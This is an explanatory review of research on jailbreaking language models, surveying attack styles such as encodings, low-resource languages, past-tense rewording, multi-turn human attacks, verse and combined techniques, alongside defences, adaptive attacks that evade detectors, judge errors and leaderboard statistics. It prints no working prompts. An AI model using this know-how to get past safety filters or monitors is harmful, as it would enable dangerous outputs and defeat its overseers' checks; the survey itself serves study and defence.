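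"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the prompt may add harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that leave no room for the usual refusal. On GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, such rules raised the attack's success rate on 32 harmful requests from 3% to 25%. Reversing the rules lowered the rate to 0%, so the effect depended on their content.

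The other is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. Models first learn from a large and varied body of text, including computer code and many languages, but the examples that teach refusal are far fewer and less varied. A model may therefore be able to follow a request in an unusual style without having learned to refuse it.

This explanation makes testable predictions. A style that the model can read but that safety training left out should often work as a jailbreak. A style the model can't read should fail, so a more capable model may be vulnerable to more styles because it can read more of them. Adding examples of a style to safety training should stop attacks in that style, but not necessarily in others.

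The check is imperfect because developers don't publish their safety training data. An outsider can rarely show that a style was missing from the data, and it is easy to claim that it was after an attack has worked. Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

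### Encodings and less common languages, 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the idea with Base64, a standard way to write data as a string of letters and digits. They took 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their own safety testing, and labelled every reply by hand. Encoding the requests raised the attack success rate from 3% to 34% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate stayed at 3% because the model failed to make sense of 91% of the encoded requests.

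Claude v1.3 also shows that training a model against one kind of attack can leave it open to others. Its developer had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, though their own table shows one working on 9% of requests. Yet for each request, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried worked on Claude, and at least one worked on GPT-4. Combinations of simple attacks did best. On a separate set of 317 requests that both models refused when asked directly, one combination worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

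Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used machine translation instead of a code. They translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to a later version of GPT-4, translated the replies back, and had people label them. In English, under 1% of the requests worked. In Zulu, 53% did, and 79% worked in at least one of four languages with little digital text (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). Only 11% worked in at least one of four widely used languages, including Mandarin and Arabic.

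The pattern fits the idea that an attack's style works only if the model understands it and safety training left it out. GPT-4 often failed to handle the languages it knew least, and about two thirds of its replies to requests in Hmong and Guarani were neither a refusal nor an answer.

Yong and colleagues also tried Base64, which worked on one request out of 520. Wei and colleagues had measured a 34% success rate on an earlier version of GPT-4. They used different requests, but a difference this large suggests that OpenAI had fixed this weakness in between. The newer version still answered more than half of the Zulu requests.

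### The past tense, 2024

Attacks can also succeed in ordinary English, without codes or rare languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a small language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. It had up to 20 tries per request, and a request counted as broken if any try worked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models in the main test. A single rewording already worked on 57% of the requests with GPT-4o, so extra tries explain only part of the increase.

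An older automated attack, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% with GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests rewritten in the past tense. Another of the eight models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against this kind of string attack, but rewriting requests in the past tense still raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%.

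OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning included the developer's safety rules. Reworded harmful requests still succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, up from 3% and 2% for direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the replies were vaguer and less useful to an attacker than one would expect from these rates. A filter in front of the models also did worse on reworded requests, blocking 27% of them compared with 78% of direct ones.

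They then ran the nearest thing to a controlled test of the coverage explanation, training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. On the other 50 requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0% when the past-tense examples made up 5% of the mix, but the model also refused 22% of harmless questions on similar topics, up from 3%. At 2% of the mix, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, and wrong refusals rose only to 6%. The missing examples were easy to add once someone had identified the gap.

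Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safety training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical harm, or models may treat questions about the past as less harmful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first is about what the training covered.

### Conversations with people, 2024

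Most tests up to this point sent one message and judged one reply, although people have conversations with chatbots. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per person. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o judged the reply harmful.

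For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-message attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The human testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher. The fourth defence, Cygnet, was a closed commercial system whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. The human testers' success rate against it was 70.4%. Almost 92% of the successful conversations on these requests took more than one message.

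The attacks by hand came from several testers, who had time to adapt and a choice of settings, while two of the automated attacks could use the model's internals, which the testers couldn't. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates directly, especially for Cygnet, because they took its automated figures from the earlier paper. Still, the automated tests were a poor guide even to how the defences ranked against the testers. Cygnet withstood automated attacks better than one of the open defences, but the testers broke Cygnet more often than they broke that defence.

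### Verse and combinations, 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) returned to single-message attacks and tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 20 poems that each ended in a harmful request, and these worked 62% of the time on average. Because 20 handwritten poems are a small and possibly lucky sample, they also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse using one fixed instruction, and these worked about 43% of the time.

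It is harder to tell how much of that comes from the verse. Bisconti and colleagues compare it with the same requests in prose and report an increase of up to 18 times in their abstract but up to three times in their introduction. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people who checked 600 of the replies largely agreed with their verdicts. But all three judges were among the 25 models under test, and one had written the verse. A reply could also count as unsafe for going along with the request without giving any usable detail. The finding that verse gets past many models' safeguards looks solid, but the exact rates are less certain.

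There is less evidence from 2026 on combining known attack styles. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested one model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b, with 70 requests in seven categories, judged by automatic criteria and people. The success rate rose from 14.3% with one known technique to 71.4% with several together. These figures equal one and five categories out of seven, so they seem to be shares of categories rather than of requests. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4 and Claude with far more data.

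### What still works on newer models

Some of these gaps have closed. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) translated 47 requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, sent them to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a jailbreak success rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, other researchers measured a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Kiswahili, using requests from the same collection.

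Conversations did much better. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 of the successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published, message by message and without adapting them to the replies. In English, they worked in 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 83.6% (GPT-4o mini) of attempts. Machine-translated versions had similar rates in Afrikaans and lower ones in isiXhosa and isiZulu, probably because the translations were poor. When native speakers corrected the wording and adapted to the replies, the average over all the languages, including English, rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. People had written the original conversations against other models in 2024, and they still worked on these models even though the dataset had been public since then.

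None of these experiments covers the models the largest companies released in the summer and autumn of 2026. The newest commercial models tested, in the verse study, date from 2025. Developers may have closed the gap for verse since then, as they seem to have done for Base64 and plain translation. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update their models without saying what changed, so outsiders often can't tell which version an old result describes. Developers can train against a style they know of, but whether this also protects against styles left out of training needs a separate test.

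### The judge can change the ranking

Every figure above also depends on who or what judged the replies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored the same experiment with three judges, and the success rate for GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4, 65% with Llama-3 70B, and 73% with a fixed set of rules. The rules also counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successful, compared with 1% for both model judges.

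A later paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), tested five families of attack on seven small, openly available models. The families were direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, attempts to cancel the model's instructions, and disguised text such as codes. Each model got 50 prompts per family. Replies were judged in two ways. A language model, Phi-4, marked each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Separately, a rule counted any reply as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The table gives success rates in percent.

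| Model | Phi-4 judge, harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4 judge, harmful only | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable of the seven models under the rule, the second safest in the first column, and the safest if only fully harmful replies count. Much of this discrepancy arises because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, while at least 49 of the 102 replies counted as successful attacks on this model were refusals with curly ones. Without those 49, its attack success rate under the rule would be 21.2%.

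Nobody has validated the Phi-4 judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge saw only the first 500 characters of each reply and was also one of the seven models under test. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful replies after they had seen the results. If only fully harmful replies count, the success rate for disguised text, the most successful attack family, falls from 62.3% to 7.1%. They also ran each prompt only once, without a fixed random seed, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures. The paper's rates are therefore weak evidence about these models, though the disagreement between its judges is informative.

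Human judges can err too. Rando and colleagues note that a non-expert can hardly tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by whether they addressed the request and did not grade their accuracy. This measures refusal reasonably well but gives little information about how much an attacker gains.

When the judge is imperfect, a longer search can also make the measured success rate less accurate. For an image classifier, searching harder brings the measured robust accuracy closer to the true value, as long as the labels still fit. But suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and a tester tries 20 rewordings of each request against a model that never gives a harmful reply. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the tester will report a success rate of about 33%, because one mistake in 20 tries is enough to count as a successful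 attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 20 tries, so their use of several judges was a necessary check, as was the human review by Li and colleagues.

The judge's errors can also favour the defender. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that filters the model's output with a classifier much like the judge. The filter removes replies the judge would mark as harmful but lets through harmful replies the judge also misses, so the defence can score almost perfectly while harmful answers still reach the attacker.

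## Can a language model be defended against jailbreak styles it was not trained on?

Some defences make a language model refuse harmful requests in styles that were missing from its training. Most of the evidence comes from held-out tests, in which researchers train on some known attacks and test on others. These tests show whether protection extends to other existing attacks, but not whether it holds when someone studies the finished defence and builds an attack to beat it. Measuring that requires an adaptive test, and several defences with excellent held-out scores have done much worse against adaptive attackers.

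### Training on attacks found by a search

Adversarial training of an image classifier runs a search for adversarial inputs at every training step. The same idea works for text if a search can find jailbreaks. The usual search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023 that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. It changes the string step by step to raise the probability that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The string usually looks like gibberish, but the request stays in plain words.

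This search is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, needed 20 minutes to compute one string against a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. At that speed, making eight new strings for each of 500 training steps would take one chip about 56 days. They therefore built R2D2, the defence that later failed against requests in the past tense, around a pool of 180 strings that the trainer keeps and improves:

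1. Draw eight strings from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model.
3. Update the model on these strings and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, start a fifth of the pool afresh so that the strings stay varied.

The whole run took 16 hours on eight chips. The update in step 3 adds up three losses. If p is the probability that the model gives to the agreeable opening, and r the probability that it gives to a fixed refusal, the first two are

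away = −log(1 − p)  and  toward = −log r

The away loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. The toward loss likewise shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. The third loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

R2D2 did very well against GCG, the attack it was trained on. GCG worked on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's chat model, which had been the most resistant. But averaged over all the attacks in the benchmark, R2D2 came third, behind the same two Llama 2 models. It resisted every attack better than the undefended version of the same model, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. R2D2 also scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable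 model scored 6.5.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks to get protection that generalises. R2D2's later failure against past-tense requests supports this conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues also compared 33 models and found none that resisted every attack. Within a family, models with 70 billion parameters were no harder to break than those with 7 billion, but robustness differed a lot between families. This suggests that robustness depends more on what developers train a model on than on its size.

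### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

A developer can't train a model on every attack style, because anyone can invent a new one. Training on many styles can protect against new ones only if they have something in common with the old. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2025 paper, proposed that they do, because new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills used in older ones. Such skills might include inventing a fictional setting, splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or demanding that the reply start in a certain way. If there are far fewer skills than jailbreaks, a model trained on the skills might refuse a jailbreak that nobody has written yet.

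To test this idea fairly, researchers would need to list the skills found in attacks published before a cut-off date, train a model on many combinations of those skills, and then test it on attacks published afterwards. If later attacks kept adding new skills as fast as earlier ones had, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The training method would be in doubt if later attacks that used only the listed skills still succeeded.

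The list also has to be specific, and fixed before anyone sees the later attacks. An entry like "disguise the request" describes almost every jailbreak, so a list of entries that broad could never be proved wrong and wouldn't tell a developer what to train on.

There is some evidence that new jailbreaks recombine known techniques. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and only reorganise the information needed to express it. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attack called Chimera that puts several known techniques into one prompt. Combinations also did better than single techniques in the earlier tests on GPT-4, Claude and gpt-oss-20b.

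Those results are less encouraging for a developer, because a model that mostly resists the separate techniques may fail when they are combined. Image classifiers trained on pixel changes and rotations similarly lost most of their robustness when an attacker used both in full. A developer would therefore have to train on combinations as well as individual skills. With 20 skills, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples, without counting variations in wording.

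Dang and colleagues also recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from seven attack families and projected them into three dimensions. The families landed in different places, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. This might mean that the model handles the styles differently, so that training on one would do little to defend against another. But a three-dimensional projection discards most of the information, and the researchers warn that it can't show whether the families have something in common in the full set of activations.

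### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid listing attacks altogether. Their method changes the model's activations during training and leaves the input alone. Split the model into its early layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and its later layers g, which turn those into an answer. Latent adversarial training then solves

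min over f and g of [ sum over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to the input x. This method instead adds δ to the model's internal state f(x), using projected gradient descent to find the δ that does the most harm. This may help if many prompts lead to a much smaller variety of internal states, because the trainer could then reach the state behind a failure without finding any prompt that causes it.

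This search reaches some states that no real input could produce. Casper and colleagues see that as an advantage, because the extra states may cover attacks that the developer hasn't thought of. They edit activations only to prepare the model for unusual inputs, not to defend against an attacker who can edit activations.

They tested latent adversarial training on a ResNet-50 image classifier, using 18 attacks from ImageNet-UA that were not used in training. They also planted trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input, and checked whether training removed them. For each method they trained many versions of the network and plotted accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy under attack. All of the best trade-offs came from latent adversarial training. The area under its curve of best trade-offs improved by 68% more than it did for ordinary adversarial training. Most of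 the networks trained against Lp attacks became more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks.

That is a good result on attacks left out of training, but the comparison favors the method. The curve joins the best points from many runs with different perturbation limits (ε) and stopping times, chosen by their scores on the held-out attacks. A developer facing unknown attacks would not have those scores. Casper and colleagues add that the result depends on which layer the trainer perturbs, and that they know of no principled way to set ε.

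The gains on text were smaller and less consistent. A classifier that detects descriptions of injury was tested on misleading texts written by people. The new method improved its area under the curve by about 1% more than adversarial training on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens in the first layer. Llama-2-7b-chat was tested on how well it forgot undesirable text after further training on good examples. The new method did better on one dataset and matched the older one on the other. In tests of whether the model forgot its trojans, each method did better on one dataset, and some settings of either method made the trojans harder to remove.

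Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their paper is only indirect evidence about them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of their method from later in 2024, in which the search pushes the activations towards a particular harmful behaviour. The original search only raises the loss.

### A limit on activations is also a threat model

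The limit ε on changes to the activations defines a set of allowed variants, just as an Lp ball does for pixels. For an input x, the set contains every state f(x) + δ with ‖δ‖ at most ε. A jailbreak x′ that carries the request x is in this set only if f(x′) lies within ε of f(x).

Suppose ε is 6, rewording a request moves the activations by 4, and translating it into Zulu moves them by 15. Training then covers the rewording but not the translation, even though all three prompts ask for the same thing. In practice, the distance is also hard to define, because a language model has a set of activations for each token and a jailbreak usually has more tokens than the plain request.

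The bound that Dai and colleagues proved for image classifiers depends on how far an unknown attack can move the features. Defending a language model through its activations helps if jailbreaks move the activations less, relative to what matters, than they move the text. Researchers have to measure this for each attack.

If ε is too large, the ball around a harmful request also contains the activations of harmless requests, and training the model to refuse everything inside the ball will make it refuse those too. Image classifiers have the same problem, since a large enough Lp ball around an image of a 3 also contains images of an 8. The overlap between some attack families and harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that this might happen well before the ball covers every jailbreak style.

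### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence that targets harmful replies rather than prompts. Its main method, representation rerouting, trains the model to redirect its activations when they start to represent harmful content. An attacker may still get past the refusal, but the model can no longer continue with a useful harmful answer. A related method instead monitors the activations and stops the reply when it detects harm.

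To check the effect, the researchers prefilled the model's response with the start of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations had changed as intended and were often much larger. When the researchers removed the part of the training that preserves ordinary refusals, the model became relatively more robust but less capable.

This approach is appealing because a model has to represent harmful content in order to write it, whatever the style of the prompt. But it still needs examples of harmful content, and the researchers note that the choice of training data influences which harmful inputs set off the circuit breakers. A harmful answer that the model represents differently from those examples could therefore fail to set them off.

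The circuit-breaker paper also claimed high robustness to attacks that can alter the token embeddings by any amount. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack, after which it succeeded every time. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), there were three changes, and the result holds for both released models.

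An attack on the embeddings can use numbers that match no real token, so only someone with the model's files can carry it out. Schwinn therefore cautions that the result may not carry over directly to ordinary jailbreaks, which are typed as text. The result still refutes the claim about unlimited embedding attacks, and it matters in practice for openly released models, whose files anyone can download. For a chatbot behind a company's website, the relevant evidence would be an adaptive attack made of real text.

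### Filtering by forbidden content

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025 and followed by a successor in 2026, work this way. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the developer allows and forbids, and separate classifiers enforce it. Listing forbidden topics is far easier than listing every style in which someone might ask about them.

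The classifier still has to recognise a forbidden topic when it is disguised, which it learns to do from examples. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare constitutional classifiers with 18 other ways of detecting jailbreaks. They describe the classifiers as expensive to train and dependent on jailbreak examples, but credit them with covering both of the causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed and with handling harmless questions that contain alarming words. They don't rate the classifiers on adaptive attacks, because they don't consider filters of this kind directly comparable with their own detector.

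Checking the reply as well as the prompt helps, because the reply has to contain the harmful content in some form, though the filter may not be able to read that form. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbroken model can help its user evade an output filter by writing the answer in code. They recommend combining filters with defences inside the model, so that an attacker has to beat both.

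Yin and colleagues argue that classifiers fitted to known attacks may lag behind new ones, and that developers who try to cover more attacks often end up with a filter that refuses more harmless requests from ordinary users. Their defence, DoubtProbe, doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. It turns the request into a structured outline, then rebuilds the request from the outline alone. If a jailbreak has scattered its harmful goal through the prompt, some pieces may get lost in the process, and comparing the two versions will show the difference. DoubtProbe also separately checks the original prompt for harmful intent, which catches requests that survive the rebuilding intact.

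With Qwen2.5-72B as the defending model, DoubtProbe reduced the success rate of a general set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%. For attacks that hide the request in code, it reduced the rate from 15.2% to 0.1%. It also blocked 2.2% of harmless requests in one collection and 1.6% in another. At the average of those two rates, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block about 19,000 of them. All of these rates come from DoubtProbe's designers.

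### A defence trained on plain requests alone

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim about unseen styles. They trained their defence on 15 harmful requests in plain words and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. With this defence, five openly available models rejected an average of 96.44% of harmful prompts from nine attack types.

AttentionSwitch leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. It adjusts the attention heads, which are the components that carry information from one token to another. Training picks a fifth of them and learns how much to turn each one up or down. For a selected head, the output at each token is multiplied by

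α = exp( log 5 · tanh(s) )

where s is a score computed from what the head is looking for at that token. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 1/5 and 5. A score of 0 leaves the head as it was. The defence does this only while the model reads the prompt, which adds very little to the running time.

The defence raised the rejection rate on the same prompts from 71.2% to 96.44%. One of the nine attack types is the plain harmful request, which the defence was trained on. Without that type, the average rose from 68.8% to 96.1%, which is still a large gain. Wrong refusals increased only a little, from 8.6% to 10.3% of harmless questions that sound harmful.

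Reporting refusals of ordinary requests matters because a model can reject attacks by rejecting everything. When Obidov and colleagues used standard fine-tuning on 30 examples instead, the models rejected 96.14% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of ordinary requests. With AttentionSwitch, they gave helpful answers to more than 97%.

The nine types are also less varied than they may seem, since six of them, including GCG, use the model's gradients to compute strings of tokens. An attack like GCG leaves the harmful request in the prompt in plain words, so a defence trained to detect plain harmful requests may still detect it. The nine types don't include separate tests of verse, rare languages, the past tense or long conversations.

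Training on a mixture of styles made little difference here. Three kinds of harmful example together gave 96.58%, compared with 98.32% for handwritten jailbreaks alone and 97.18% for GCG alone. Each run used only 15 harmful examples and all the scores were high, so this is weak evidence against training on a wide mixture. The judging model also added some noise, since it disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of a sample of responses to harmful prompts, roughly the failure rate it was measuring.

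### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The 96.44% comes from a fixed set of attack prompts. Obidov and colleagues also reran two of the attacks against the defended models. GCG computed new strings against the defence, and PAIR refined its prompts using the defended model's replies. The table gives the percentage of prompts rejected. In every case the defence had been trained only on plain harmful requests.

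| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, fixed | GCG, adaptive | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 98.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35.3 | 94.5 | 87.7 | 30.2 | 89.4 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 47.2 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 57.9 | 97.4 | 89.4 |
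| Mean | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |

Across the two attacks, the share of prompts that got through rose from 5.3% to 14.8% when the attacks adapted. The defence still helped, since 40.8% got through the undefended models, and it beat two rival defences in almost every adaptive comparison. But the fixed test made the defence look much stronger than it was for some models. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98.3% of the fixed PAIR prompts but 78.3% of the adaptive ones, only 7 percentage points more than with no defence.

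These adaptive attacks are also fairly mild. Both are standard searches run against the defended model, and neither was redesigned to exploit how AttentionSwitch works. An attacker who knew that it scales attention heads could try to build a search based on that. The average adaptive rejection rate of 85.2% is therefore better read as an upper limit on robustness to these kinds of attack, like the robust accuracy of an image classifier.

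JBShield, for example, is a defence that flags a prompt only if the model's activations show strong enough signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded 0% of the time in some settings on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar then built an attack designed to evade detection while getting a harmful answer. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full version of the defence, which also steers the model's response, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Setting up the detector again with more examples did not help.

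Zhang and colleagues did something similar to four detectors that inspect a model's internal signals. One of them, HiddenDetect, measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the direction associated with refusal. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then included the detector in the attacker's search. It caught almost nothing, and 78% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna-7B escaped detection and got a harmful answer. Other researchers had already reported the same pattern in October 2025, when they defeated a dozen published defences with attacks adapted to them.

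A defence fails this way because its designer chose a measurement that separates today's attacks from harmless prompts. An attacker who knows the measurement can search for jailbreaks that score like harmless prompts. The held-out attacks were not designed to do this, so a detector can catch all of them and still be easy to evade.

Both teams then proposed replacements that follow a prompt through many layers of the model. An attacker would need a prompt that looks harmless at every layer but still gets a harmful answer, and these two aims may conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector without any jailbreaks and tested it on ten attacks. Against an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B, it still caught 85%. Derya and Sunar report that their strongest attack on their own detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

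Those figures are much better than the older detectors', but each team designed the attack on its own defence, as JBShield's designers had. The attacks behind JBShield's 0% had already been modified to weaken the sign of harmful content that the detector looks for, and the simpler modifications that Derya and Sunar tried first did not reliably beat it either.

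## What does it show when tests of a deployed model find no working attack?

A failed search for attacks puts an upper limit on how often the same search would succeed, but gives little information about a different search. Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had different results. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 prepared attacks on the released model and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing before the release. Both results can be right because the attacks, the testers' access and the safeguards all differed.

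### How FAR.AI searched

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as an invented technical book with gaps for the model to fill in. Another 21 are additions, such as a persona or a made-up earlier conversation in which the model complied. Seventeen are transformations, which encode the text or turn it into a picture, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Most came from published papers, code collections and online forums. The team rewrote them because developers tend to block the exact wording of prompts that circulate widely.

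These techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems in order to test them, put together 500 more by hand. The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three stages for a given model and domain:

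1. Try it on 8 requests. Continue if at least 4 work.
2. Try it on 24 other requests. Continue if at least half work.
3. Try it on all 72. If at least 75% work, it counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The table counts the attacks that passed all three stages in at least one domain. The cost is the random search's spending on the model per universal jailbreak it produced.

| Model (developer) | Random attacks, of 1,000 | Expert attacks, of 500 | Total | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
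|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none.

The lack of successful attacks is informative because the same attacks broke two other models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been as weak against the random attacks as Gemini, the chance that all 1,000 would fail would have been less than one in 70 million. So the models do differ, at least against attacks of this kind. FAR.AI doesn't claim more than that. Its Minimal Standard lists the attacks it thinks every frontier model should withstand. Models that fail it can be broken with techniques that other developers already block, but other attacks may still work on a model that passes. *Introducing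 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the result for the two strong models as "not a certificate of safety".

### What no success in 1,000 tries rules out

Suppose a fraction p of the attacks that the random generator can produce would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success:

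p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. It implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of this generator's attacks are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A limit of 0.3% is small, but the generator can produce more than 100 million attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. If only one attack in 10,000 worked, there would still be about 10,000 working attacks, and a test of this size would find none of them about 90% of the time. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many draws.

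The limit is also looser for any single core strategy. Each one got about 43 of the random attacks, so even with no successes among them, attacks built on that strategy could work up to about 7% of the time.

None of this carries over to attacks produced in other ways. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's, although both sets used the same 67 techniques. Estimating the expert's rate from the random attacks would have given a figure about 25 times too low. A limit of 0.3% for random combinations therefore sets no limit for attacks from a skilled person, from an automated search that learns from the model's replies, or from a technique missing from the list.

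The 500 expert attacks don't supply a second limit of this kind. The rule of three would give 0.6%, but it assumes independent draws, and a single red-teamer chose these attacks, reusing favourite techniques across the core strategies. If a filter detects one of those techniques, many attacks fail together. In the extreme case, 500 small variations on one idea amount to a single trial, and one failed trial is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. The right limit lies somewhere between 0.6% and 95%, but nobody can say exactly where.

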